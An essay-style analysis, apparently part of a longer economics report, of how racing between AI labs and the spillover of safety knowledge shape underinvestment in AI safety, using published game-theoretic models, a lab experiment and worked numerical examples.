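Much of the literature on such races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, each of n teams has some level of skill, which is partly luck, and chooses how safe to be. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The less safe that team is, the more likely a disaster.

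Suppose skill can vary as much as safety, no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, and losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster. With n teams, the chance of disaster is then 1 − 1/n, or 50% with two teams and 75% with four. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But that cut can cause a disaster only if the team wins, which is less likely with more rivals. Each team therefore risks less by cutting safety when there are more teams. Since only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in this model, the extra danger comes entirely from the race, not from the number of systems in use.

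Adding teams can make this race less dangerous, but only if skill matters much more than risk-taking. If each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', only the less skilled teams take risks, and in a large field the winner is unlikely to be one of them. When skill can vary four times as much as safety and losing to a rival is half as bad as a disaster, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 4.7% chance of disaster with two teams and 4.0% with five.

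### Separating the race from the externality

Gan combined the race with a shared catastrophe and worked out how much each contributes. In Gan's main scenario, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a prize that makes up half of the industry's value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning, so a lab with a year's lead over two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

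The model turns on how much safety a lab demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures safety by the hazard, the monthly risks of catastrophe added up over the whole period, which is close to a probability when the numbers are small. A racing lab accepts another month only if a month's delay by every lab would reduce the hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (what a lab loses by receiving its profits a month later), κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

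The formula follows from one lab's decision. If one of the three labs waits a month while the others carry on, the delay in profits reduces its expected value by 0.25% and its worse odds in the contest reduce it by another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. The lab produces a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay reduces the hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three would. For the lab to break even, a month's delay by all three would therefore have to reduce the hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

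If a common rule made all three labs wait together, none would fall behind in the contest, and each would benefit from the other two's caution. They would then accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, which is r. The rest of the threshold comes from the two forces Gan wants to separate. The hazard externality, (N − 1)r, adds 0.5%, because a lab that waits alone is the only one delayed, while its rivals share the benefit. The contest, κ(N − 1)π, adds 7.5%.

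Adding labs raises both terms. The threshold is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at any given pace stays the same however many labs share it, so they reflect only the change in incentives and not the danger from having more systems.

Gan also considered the opposite assumption, closer to the running model, that each lab adds its own fixed hazard. One lab's delay then removes the same amount of danger however many rivals it has, so without the contest its threshold stays at 0.75%. The contest term peaks at three labs and then declines, because each lab has a smaller chance of winning the prize. Labs therefore don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because there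 were more sources of danger.

Diluted stakes do a lot of damage in the running model and none here because safety has a fixed cost only in the running model. There, a unit of research costs $40 billion whether the lab is worth $4 trillion or $1 trillion, so a smaller lab has less reason to buy it. Here, a month's delay costs a lab a percentage of its own value, so when its stake shrinks, the cost and the benefit of waiting shrink together. Dilution should therefore weaken a lab's testing and monitoring more than its willingness to delay a release.

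The gap still widens with delay, but for a different reason. In Gan's equations with a fixed hazard for each lab, the threshold that is best for the labs jointly falls from 0.25% with three labs to 0.125% with six, because each lab's haste endangers more rivals. The threshold for labs that decide separately stays at 0.75%, even without a contest.

### How much of the danger comes from the race

In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the three labs race and 6% under the common rule that suits them best. Removing only the contest lowers the chance to 12%, and removing only the hazard externality lowers it to 33%. Because either change eliminates most of the risk, the share attributed to the contest depends on which is removed first.

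| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest's share if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The hazard externality accounts for the rest, so on average it is the smaller cause when racing carries a 75% risk and the larger cause at 25%. The order matters because each cause multiplies the other's effect. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much hazard for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize.

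The strength of the contest is largely assumed. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strong the contest had to be to explain this. If racing carries less than about a 12% risk, no contest is needed, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would make labs put in at least half. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 to 10%. Those estimates are not for an all-out race, which would presumably be more dangerous, but they show how much the calculated strength depends on a risk that nobody knows.

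A more serious limitation is that Gan's hazard externality includes only losses to other labs. The common rule is the one that most benefits the three labs, without counting losses to everyone else. In the running model, those uncounted losses make up $96 trillion of the $99 trillion that a lab ignores. The 91% figure therefore cannot be read as the race's share of the industry's underspending on safety.

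Combining the two models gives a rough estimate of the effect of outside losses. With three labs, the world loses 75 times one lab's stake in a catastrophe. A lab that counted the whole loss would accept another month's delay for a hazard reduction of only 0.11%, even with the contest at full strength. This is below the 0.25% that the labs would accept under their own common rule. Making labs count the outside losses first would therefore close Gan's entire gap, leaving none of it to attribute to the contest. The comparison ignores what the world loses by waiting longer for AI's benefits. Counting that loss would raise the 0.11% threshold, perhaps by a lot.

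*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about entry using a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people.) If the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. In Gan's model a new lab brings its own computing power, and in the running model labs can always buy more research. A fixed pool may be the better description when the supply of chips or skilled researchers is limited. Safety research could then shrink as labs enter, whereas in the running model total spending on it grew.

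They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it had stayed out of the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also lowers risk in markets below the critical size, because better-funded firms can increase safety as well as speed, but it raises risk in larger markets.

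### Can shared danger make labs slow down?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that even a large risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab does not give the labs a reason to stop. In its model, two developers are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy takes most or all of the system's value if it is safe, and both suffer the same damage if it isn't. Each developer therefore expects the same damage whether it deploys or holds back, so the damage cancels out when it compares the two choices.

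Suppose deployment costs $90 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. Going first is then better than going second whenever the system is worth more than $100 billion. If an unsafe system would cost each developer $1 trillion, deployment has a positive expected value only when the system is worth more than $211 billion. Tan calls the range between these two figures the suicide region, where a developer deploys although it expects to lose money. If the damage were $10 trillion, the region would stretch from $100 billion to about $1.2 trillion. Developers would be no more cautious, because the $100 billion threshold would not change, and they would deploy at an expected loss in many more situations.

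Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also refrains, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. Tan assumes that in the AGI race, the other developer will deploy anyway.

If each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, which can't be true of both, the possible damage does affect their decisions, but by making them hurry. A developer that puts the chance of success at 90% for its own system and 85% for its rival's would value finishing first by an extra $500 billion if failure would cause $10 trillion in damage.

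Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see what the other has done. Safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it grows with the gap. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plans) is for both to race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. When it is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium but racing is not.

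The two models differ on what one firm can achieve by holding back. In Tan's model, a developer that waits changes who deploys but not whether a disaster happens. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger depends only on the leading firm, so it stops growing if the leader pauses. A follower adds no danger until it overtakes the leader. The leader can protect its own profits by stopping, and a follower that catches up has the same reason to stop.

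New entrants should make the real situation more like Tan's. In the running model, one of two equal labs can halve the total risk by making its systems perfectly safe, but one of ten can cut it by only a tenth. A lab also has more reason to believe that someone else will press ahead when there are nine other labs. Fudenberg and Koh studied only two firms, so their result is weak evidence that a larger industry would restrain itself.

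Even with two firms, the risk of disaster has to be very high before they do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points faster each year than pacing would. Starting from a safe position, the firms do better by racing together unless this exposes them to a disaster risk equivalent to about 10% a year. At 5% they would race, although the expected loss to the world would be $5 trillion a year at the running model's prices. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of society's losses as well as their own profits.

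Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes racing ahead more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh note that real labs keep some of their most capable systems private. They also report that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development to let safety research catch up, and that the heads of other American AI firms soon voiced support. Such statements would make sense at an intermediate level of hazard, where both firms might prefer to slow down but each needs to know that the other will. Kunreuther and Heal's airlines were in the same position. But voicing support is easy, and a firm that intended to keep racing could do it too.

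### An experimental race

These results are all theoretical. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple version of the race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave them a larger immediate payment. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency.

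Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that would make them lose everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. A player who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

Players were not significantly more careful at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Players' general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

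The opponent's behaviour better predicted switches to Unsafe. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their opponent, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players may have been copying, retaliating or trying to keep up, but the data cannot show which.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would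 need to confirm them.

The experiment is more relevant to the race for first place than to the catastrophe externality. A setback harmed only the reckless player, so there was no uncounted harm, and players still often chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 90%. Every race had two players, so the experiment did not test whether people would take more risks against three rivals than against one.

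## Why a lab does not capture the full benefit of its safety knowledge

The project that the lab turned down in the opening example would have been worthwhile for the AI industry even if a catastrophe hurt nobody outside it. It would have cost $400 million and saved the lab $200 million. If each lab loses its stake only in its own accidents, the method would also have saved each of the three rivals $100 million. If the lab could have charged them that much, it would have made $100 million on the project instead of losing $200 million.

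### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why knowledge is hard to sell. It can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to pass on. A rival doesn't know what a lab's safety method is worth until it sees how the method works, and by then it no longer needs to pay. If the lab withholds the details, the rival has to guess and may offer only what similar methods have been worth on average. Even learning that an approach works helps the rival, because its own researchers then know where to look.

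Suppose one rival pays the $100 million anyway. It can copy the method for the other two labs at almost no cost, and would gain by selling it to them for $50 million each. The original lab then collects $100 million instead of $300 million, and the project loses money.

A patent could forbid the resale, but Arrow doubted that any law could make an inventor the full owner of something as intangible as information. In his example, tests show that a certain metal resists heat. The tests benefit everyone who uses the metal for that reason, as well as an inventor who decides to try related metals. The discovery would be fully rewarded only if all of them paid for it, along with anyone who used that inventor's results. It would be just as hard to charge everyone who benefits from a finding about how language models represent deception.

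Charging for knowledge also reduces the good it does. Since sharing costs almost nothing, the best price for knowledge that already exists is close to zero, but at that price nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. Restricting the use of safety knowledge can be very costly. Other labs' use of the method accounted for $30 billion of the $50 billion it was worth to the world. If a lab kept the method secret, the world would lose that $30 billion and the lab would still save only $200 million, because keeping rivals from learning the method doesn't make the lab's own accidents less likely. Secrecy makes the lab richer only if being safer than its rivals wins it customers.

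Richard Nelson made a similar argument about basic research in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he recalled arguing that universities and public laboratories were usually better places for such research than companies, because they were more used to publishing everything. He also still believed that patents on basic findings would slow technological progress. Progress depends on many people trying competing ideas, and some patent holders have used their rights to shut out competing researchers. A patent on a method for detecting deception in AI systems could stop rivals from improving the method as well as from using it.

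### How training on human feedback spread

Safety knowledge spreads easily, even though it is hard to sell. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, described an early version. People watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to get high scores from that model. The method interested safety researchers because it can teach a goal that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula.

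Rivals could read the 2017 paper, and in 2022 OpenAI also published the method it had used to make its language models follow instructions. Researchers took their experience with them when they changed jobs, a route that Arrow had pointed out. A company can ask departing staff to keep its secrets, but they will still remember which approaches failed. Dario Amodei and Jan Leike both co-wrote the 2017 paper. Amodei left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, which soon used RLHF to train its own assistant. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then, in 2024, to Anthropic.

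Labs and other companies have also given away tools and data. Anthropic released a large collection of human judgements in 2022, and Meta used it the following year to train Llama 2. Hugging Face offers free software for training models on such judgements.

In 2023 a team at Stanford imitated one of OpenAI's models by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples that the OpenAI model had generated. This cost less than $600. The copy followed instructions well in early tests, but the team warned that it lacked adequate safety measures. Imitation may therefore transfer useful behaviour more readily than safe behaviour.

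Trout lists two later methods as descendants of RLHF. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaces some human judges with a model that compares answers against written principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and also uses a model as the judge. The resemblance suggests that ideas have also flowed back to OpenAI, although its researchers could have had the same idea independently. By October 2026, Tsoy treated RLHF as a standard technique, available both to companies that supply language models and to firms that build on them.

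In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Each learned about weaknesses in its models from tests its rival had paid to design. This was closer to barter than to free-riding, and it avoided the problem of setting a price, but barter works only when both labs have something to offer.

These examples show that the spillover rate β is above zero, but not how large it is. It is probably below 1, because copying takes skill. A lab with no safety researchers would struggle to use another lab's findings, which gives it one reason to hire some.

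### Business stealing

OpenAI earned some return on its work on human feedback, because the technique helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use and customers paid for that. A company can even do too much research of this kind when it wins customers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab can spend $1 billion to make its chatbot slightly more reliable. The improvement is worth $600 million to users, but it would also let the lab take customers who bring its rivals $2 billion in profit. The lab goes ahead, and society loses $400 million because the $2 billion has only moved from one company to another, which economists call business stealing.

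Spillovers weaken the motive. If rivals can copy the improvement within weeks, few customers will switch, and the lab might gain only $500 million. The lab then drops the project, which in this case is the right decision for society. Trout describes spillovers and business stealing as working against each other.

The spillover of knowledge to rivals and the incentive to win their customers may roughly cancel out for research on everyday reliability, but probably not for research on catastrophes. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe attracts few customers, so competition for customers produces little excess research to offset the spillover. Trout adds that when accidents hurt only third parties, research doesn't make the product better for the buyer, so it can win business only by lowering the firm's costs.

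### The turning point in a two-firm model

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out which effect is stronger in a market with two firms. The firms sell the same product. Each decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. A unit of research lowers the firm's own production cost by one unit and its rival's by β, the same spillover rate as in the running model. Each firm's output then comes to

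output = [(a − A) + (2 − β) × own research + (2β − 1) × rival's research] / 3b

Here a is the highest price any buyer would pay, A is the cost of making one unit before any research, and b measures how fast the price falls as the firms produce more.

The sign of (2β − 1) determines whether a firm gains or loses from its rival's research. Each unit of that research lowers the firm's own production cost by β and the rival's by 1. In this kind of market, a firm's output depends twice as much on its own cost as on its rival's, so the firm's lower cost accounts for the 2β. The rival's lower cost lets it take some of the firm's sales, which accounts for the −1. The two effects cancel out at β = ½.

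Below ½, each firm's research harms the other. A firm that decides alone ignores this harm, so it does more research than the two would choose together. Above ½, it does less, because it ignores the benefit of its research to the other firm. The table uses their formulas with illustrative values: a − A = 100, b = 1, and a cost of 2x² for x units of research.

| Spillover rate β | Research per firm if each decides alone | Research per firm if they choose research jointly | Social optimum per firm |
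|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 0.75 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 35.4 |

As the spillover rate rises from 0.25 to 0.75, research by competing firms falls by more than a quarter, while the socially optimal amount rises by more than 80%. The optimum rises because each finding helps both firms almost equally. Business stealing never pushes research above the optimum in this model. Even firms that choose their research jointly do too little, because they still compete for customers afterwards and pass part of the gain to them through lower prices.

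The threshold of ½ depends on how much research harms a competitor. Safety knowledge in the running model lowers the chance of a catastrophe without winning anyone's customers, so a rival can use it without harming the lab that produced it. The threshold then drops to zero, and labs that decided jointly would do more research at any positive spillover rate. For example, two labs that would each lose $2 trillion in an accident of their own stop at a 2% chance of catastrophe when they decide separately. If they decided jointly, with β = ½, they would continue to 1.33%. Real safety research falls between the two models, depending on how much it helps to sell the product.

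### Estimates from ordinary industries

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the value of alignment research its producers capture, but economists have estimated this for research in general. A firm may learn from a competitor's research and also lose customers because of it, and these two effects are hard to separate. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them using two decades of data on US companies. They used patents to see which companies worked on similar technologies, and sales to see which competed in the same markets. Companies that are close in one respect may be far apart in the other. For example, a chip maker and a phone maker may patent similar inventions but sell to different buyers.

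A simple comparison could still mislead, because a scientific breakthrough might lead many companies in a field to do more research and also make them more productive. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. If a tax cut makes research cheaper for some companies, they will do more of it whether or not their field has just had a breakthrough. Any later improvement at companies with similar technology is then more likely to be a spillover.

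They found that the benefits of shared technology outweighed business stealing, and that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* and found that the ratio of social to private returns on additional research had risen from about 3 to about 4, so a company was capturing roughly a quarter of the value. Ignoring outside losses, the invented project at the start was worth $500 million to the four labs together and $200 million to the one that would have paid for it, a ratio of 2.5, which is within the range of these estimates.

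Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) cites estimates that £1 of research produces between £5 and £20 of social value. These estimates compare benefits with spending, while the ratio of 4 compares society's return with the company's. The estimates therefore don't show that companies capture only a fifth or a twentieth of the benefits.

The ratio may be higher for alignment research. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller companies' research had lower social returns because they worked more in technological niches, where fewer others could use their findings. Frontier labs build very similar systems, so most of what one learns about safety is relevant to the rest. The private returns in these estimates also include money from sales, including sales to customers taken from rivals, and research on rare catastrophes earns little this way. But even a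 ratio of 4 is much smaller than the gap of 25 that the catastrophe externality alone creates for a single lab in the running model.

### Refinements and exploratory research

The average across all research is a poor guide to which alignment projects labs neglect. Trout contrasts small improvements to established techniques, such as RLHF, with exploratory work that needs scientific breakthroughs. Many experts doubt that small improvements will be enough as systems become more capable. Some want to build AI that is safe by design or can be mathematically proven safe. Trout's examples of young fields with much basic work left to do include methods for getting useful work out of untrusted AI systems, and mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a neural network.

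A refinement often improves the product within months, so the lab earns something before its rivals catch up, but an exploratory finding may be useful only as a starting point for more research. Arrow expected underinvestment to be greatest in exploratory work, because it is harder to charge for an idea that leads to other ideas than for one that goes straight into a product. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a correction to their earlier article, likewise noted that generic, early-stage research should spill over more than applied development. Labs may therefore have the least commercial reason to look for the alignment findings with the widest use.

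Exploratory research also has large upfront costs. A lab has to hire a team and pay for computing power long before it knows whether anything will work, and the cost is the same whether the finding protects one model or a hundred. Such research makes most sense for someone who collects the benefits from all hundred. Arrow also pointed out that no insurer will cover a failed research project, since the researchers would then have less reason to make it succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but a start-up that bets on one approach to alignment cannot.

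Labs can struggle to tell in advance which kind of research a project will turn out to be. Nelson describes how William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Trying to understand why led Shockley to new physics and a Nobel Prize. Conversely, RLHF began in an exploratory paper about simulated robots and video games and became a standard part of commercial chatbots. A lab may therefore fund some exploratory safety work hoping it will become a product.

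Labs also have reasons other than sales to do such work. Arrow noted that prestige and other non-financial motives are important in basic research. A lab that publishes good safety research may find it easier to recruit scientists, many of whom care about the danger for its own sake. A lab's inability to capture the full benefit of exploratory work is therefore a reason to expect too little of it, but not a reason to expect none.

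Trout's evidence that labs neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, its only team devoted to controlling future superhuman systems. Journalists have reported that leading firms rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. Trout also cites a survey that asked machine learning experts, in two versions, how much priority safety research should get. When the examples of safety research included less dangerous problems such as biased decisions, about as many respondents wanted more priority for it, but fewer said "much more". Trout infers that they considered catastrophic risks especially neglected. All of this is consistent with knowledge spillovers, but also with a race for first place or labs' indifference to outside harm. Spillovers also don't explain the rushed tests, which are mainly a failure of care.

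A lab that makes a safety discovery may have a good reason to keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make systems more capable, so publishing them can help spread dangerous abilities. But a lab that wanted to protect its lead could give the same reason, and outsiders would have trouble telling which motive was the real one.

### A supplier and its business customers

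Even a lab's own customers may not pay in full for its safety work, as in Tsoy's model of a language-model supplier. Suppose competing travel agencies use the supplier's model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, it damages the agency's reputation, but the supplier loses nothing directly. The supplier cares about safety only because the agencies will pay higher fees for a safer model.

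The supplier and the agencies can both pay for safety training. The supplier's training improves the model for all the agencies, while an agency's training improves only its own chatbot. If the supplier does more, each agency can do less and save money. But the supplier has to pay for its training before it negotiates fees with each agency, so they bargain only over how to divide the gains, not over the money already spent.

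When agencies pay a flat subscription and still do some training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the supplier's investment, as a fraction of what would be best for the industry's total profits, is

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the share of the gains that the supplier wins in negotiations, and ρ measures how well its training data carries over to the agencies' tasks. Both lie between 0 and 1. If both are ½, the supplier uses only about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. Together the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but they have no way to do so because each negotiates its fee separately.

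Competition among the agencies, by contrast, leads each to train its own chatbot more than would maximise their combined profits, because a safer chatbot lowers its costs and lets it take bookings from the others. Business stealing therefore improves safety here. With four agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, an agency's cost cut raises its own profit by twice as much as it raises the industry's.

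But more competition also reduces each agency's profits, and therefore what it gains from training. So total safety investment can fall as the first few agencies enter, and rise only when there are enough of them to make the supplier's training worthwhile.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes and considers only smaller, more frequent failures. In an extension with several suppliers, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. These suppliers don't learn from one another, so the result is not evidence about spillovers between labs.

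### Benefits that a single lab would also miss

Users can gain more from safety knowledge than they pay for it, even when the lab has no rivals. Suppose a single lab could fix a fault for $110 million. One customer would pay up to $100 million for the fix and another up to $40 million, so it is worth $140 million in total. If the lab has to charge everyone the same price, it can earn $100 million by selling to the first customer only, or $80 million by selling to both. Neither amount covers the cost, so the lab doesn't fix the fault.

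Arrow found a similar problem with inventions that make a product cheaper to produce. An inventor who licenses a modest improvement to a competitive industry can collect its whole value in royalties, because the product's price doesn't change. After a major invention, the price falls and buyers keep part of the benefit. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions. A monopolist has less reason to invent than an outsider licensing to a competitive industry, because the invention would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns.

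Companies that don't exist yet may also benefit from a lab's safety research. The single lab in the running model buys about 3 units of it. Suppose a start-up worth $100 billion later begins to build similar systems. Its stake is below the $200 billion at which safety research starts to pay, so it would buy none, and its chance of causing a catastrophe would be 20%. If it can use half of what the first lab learned, that chance falls to about 4.5%. This reduces the world's expected loss by more than $15 trillion, and the first lab receives nothing for it.

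If the four labs in the opening example merged, the new company would count the $300 million that the method saved its former rivals, and it would fund the project. It would still have no reason to count the method's value to a start-up that did not yet exist.

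## How the knowledge spillover changes as developers are added

A single lab has no rivals to learn from its research. Each lab added after it can use the others' findings without paying. To isolate this knowledge spillover, suppose each lab has to pay the full $100 trillion if its systems cause a catastrophe and loses nothing if a rival's do. No real lab could pay that much, but the assumption removes the catastrophe externality.

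### A gap that grows with each new lab

With h as a lab's remaining chance of causing a catastrophe, one more unit of research is now worth D·h to the lab that buys it. Each of its n − 1 rivals can use a share β of the unit, which prevents another β·D·h of expected losses at each of them. The gap is the benefit to everyone divided by the benefit to the lab:

gap = [D·h + (n − 1)·β·D·h] / (D·h) = 1 + β(n − 1)

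With β = ½, the gap is 1 for a single lab, 2.5 for four labs and 5.5 for ten. If rivals could use everything a lab learned, the gap would equal the number of labs. The project in the opening example matches the four-lab case. It prevented $20 billion of expected losses at the lab that developed it and $30 billion at its three rivals, so even a fully liable lab would have counted only $20 billion of the $50 billion.

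The size of the catastrophe cancels out of the formula, so a deadlier technology widens the gap caused by the catastrophe externality but not the one caused by the knowledge spillover.

### Lower spending at the same risk

It would be natural to expect that a wider gap means more danger. In this case it doesn't.

Suppose first that four fully liable labs work in complete secrecy. Each buys research until another unit would save it only as much as it costs (D·h = c). By then each lab has spent $249 billion and has a 0.04% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 0.16%. Now suppose that half of what each lab learns reaches each of the others. If no lab changed its spending, each would have two and a half times as much knowledge as before, and its chance of causing a catastrophe would be about one in 28 million. Another unit of research would then save a lab less than $4 million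 and cost it $40 billion.

So the labs cut back until another unit is again worth $40 billion to each. By then each lab spends only $99 billion, and its own risk has returned to 0.04%. Total risk is 0.16%, the same as under secrecy.

The optimum does change, because each finding now protects four labs, so it is worth buying more knowledge than before. The best total risk falls to 0.064%, at a cost of about $114 billion per lab. Free-riding labs miss this reduction, but total risk is no higher than it would be if labs learned nothing from each other.

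The forgone improvement is also fairly small. Compared with secrecy, the spillover saves the four labs $597 billion in research costs. Moving to the optimum would save the world another $37 billion in research costs and expected losses combined. The labs thus get 94% of the possible benefit from sharing, despite a gap of 2.5. The forgone improvement grows with the number of labs, as the table shows for β = ½.

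| Labs | Gap | Spending per lab | Total risk | Total risk at the optimum | Net benefit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $249 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | $0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | $166 billion | 0.08% | 0.053% | $5 billion |
| 4 | 2.5 | $99 billion | 0.16% | 0.064% | $37 billion |
| 10 | 5.5 | $45 billion | 0.40% | 0.073% | $203 billion |

Total risk rises with the number of labs because each lab's risk stays at 0.04%. The optimal total risk hardly rises beyond the first few labs and never exceeds 0.08%, because each finding is more useful in a larger industry.

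Other models have the same feature. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a computer system's reliability depends on its maintainers' combined effort. As identical maintainers join, their combined effort stays the same while the best amount rises. In Tsoy's model of a language-model supplier, business customers do less safety training of their own when the supplier does more. If they want the equivalent of 1,000 training examples and the supplier provides 400, each adds 600. If the supplier provides 700, each adds only 300, so the chatbots are no safer. They become safer only once the supplier provides more than 1,000, because the customers then have no training of their own left to cut.

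d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's example of two competing firms comes close to the same result, though their firms also take each other's customers. Research per firm fell from 11.1 to 7.9 units as the spillover rate rose from 0.25 to 0.75. But if we add what each firm learned from the other, it had about 14 units of usable knowledge in both cases.

The exact cancellation depends on the running model's fixed price of $40 billion a unit. Research may well become more expensive as a lab does more of it at once. Gan assumes that a lab which quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to safety learns only 1.5 times as fast. Suppose the price of a unit rises in proportion to how much the lab has already bought, and reaches $40 billion at the 6.2 units that a secretive lab buys. With β = ½, each of the four labs buys only 2.8 units, at which point the next one costs $18 billion. Because research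 is cheaper at that point, it is worth continuing for longer, and total risk falls from 0.16% to 0.072%. With rising costs, spillovers therefore make the world safer even though labs free-ride on them, but risk stays above the optimum of 0.032%.

### When new labs also dilute each other's stakes

If each lab instead loses only its share of a $4 trillion market, and only in its own accidents, a new entrant also reduces what every other lab stands to lose. The spillover rate still has no effect on risk. With four labs, each reduces its chance of causing a catastrophe to 4%, for a total of 16%, and the spillover rate changes only how much they spend to reach that level.

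| Labs | Chance for each lab | Industry spending, β = 0 | Industry spending, β = ½ | Industry spending, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $120 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| 2 | 2% | $184 billion | $123 billion | $92 billion |
| 4 | 4% | $258 billion | $103 billion | $64 billion |
| 10 | 10% | $277 billion | $50 billion | $28 billion |
| 20 | 20% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With 20 labs, each has a stake of $200 billion, and even the first unit of research is worth no more to a lab than it costs. No lab funds any research, so there is no knowledge to spill over. Research falls to zero because the stake is split among so many labs, and this would happen at the same number of labs if they kept every finding secret.

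The table shows that safety spending can be a misleading measure of how safe an industry is. Four labs that share everything spend a quarter as much as four secretive ones, but the risk is the same. Two labs with β = ½ spend slightly more than a single lab would, but the total risk is four times as high. Without some measure of what the labs know, an observer who sees safety spending fall as labs enter can't tell whether they are learning from each other or have stopped caring about safety.

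### Duplicated work and different approaches

Secrecy also wastes money, because labs repeat each other's discoveries. Four fully liable labs that share nothing spend $994 billion to learn what a single lab could learn for $249 billion, and ten would spend about $2.5 trillion.

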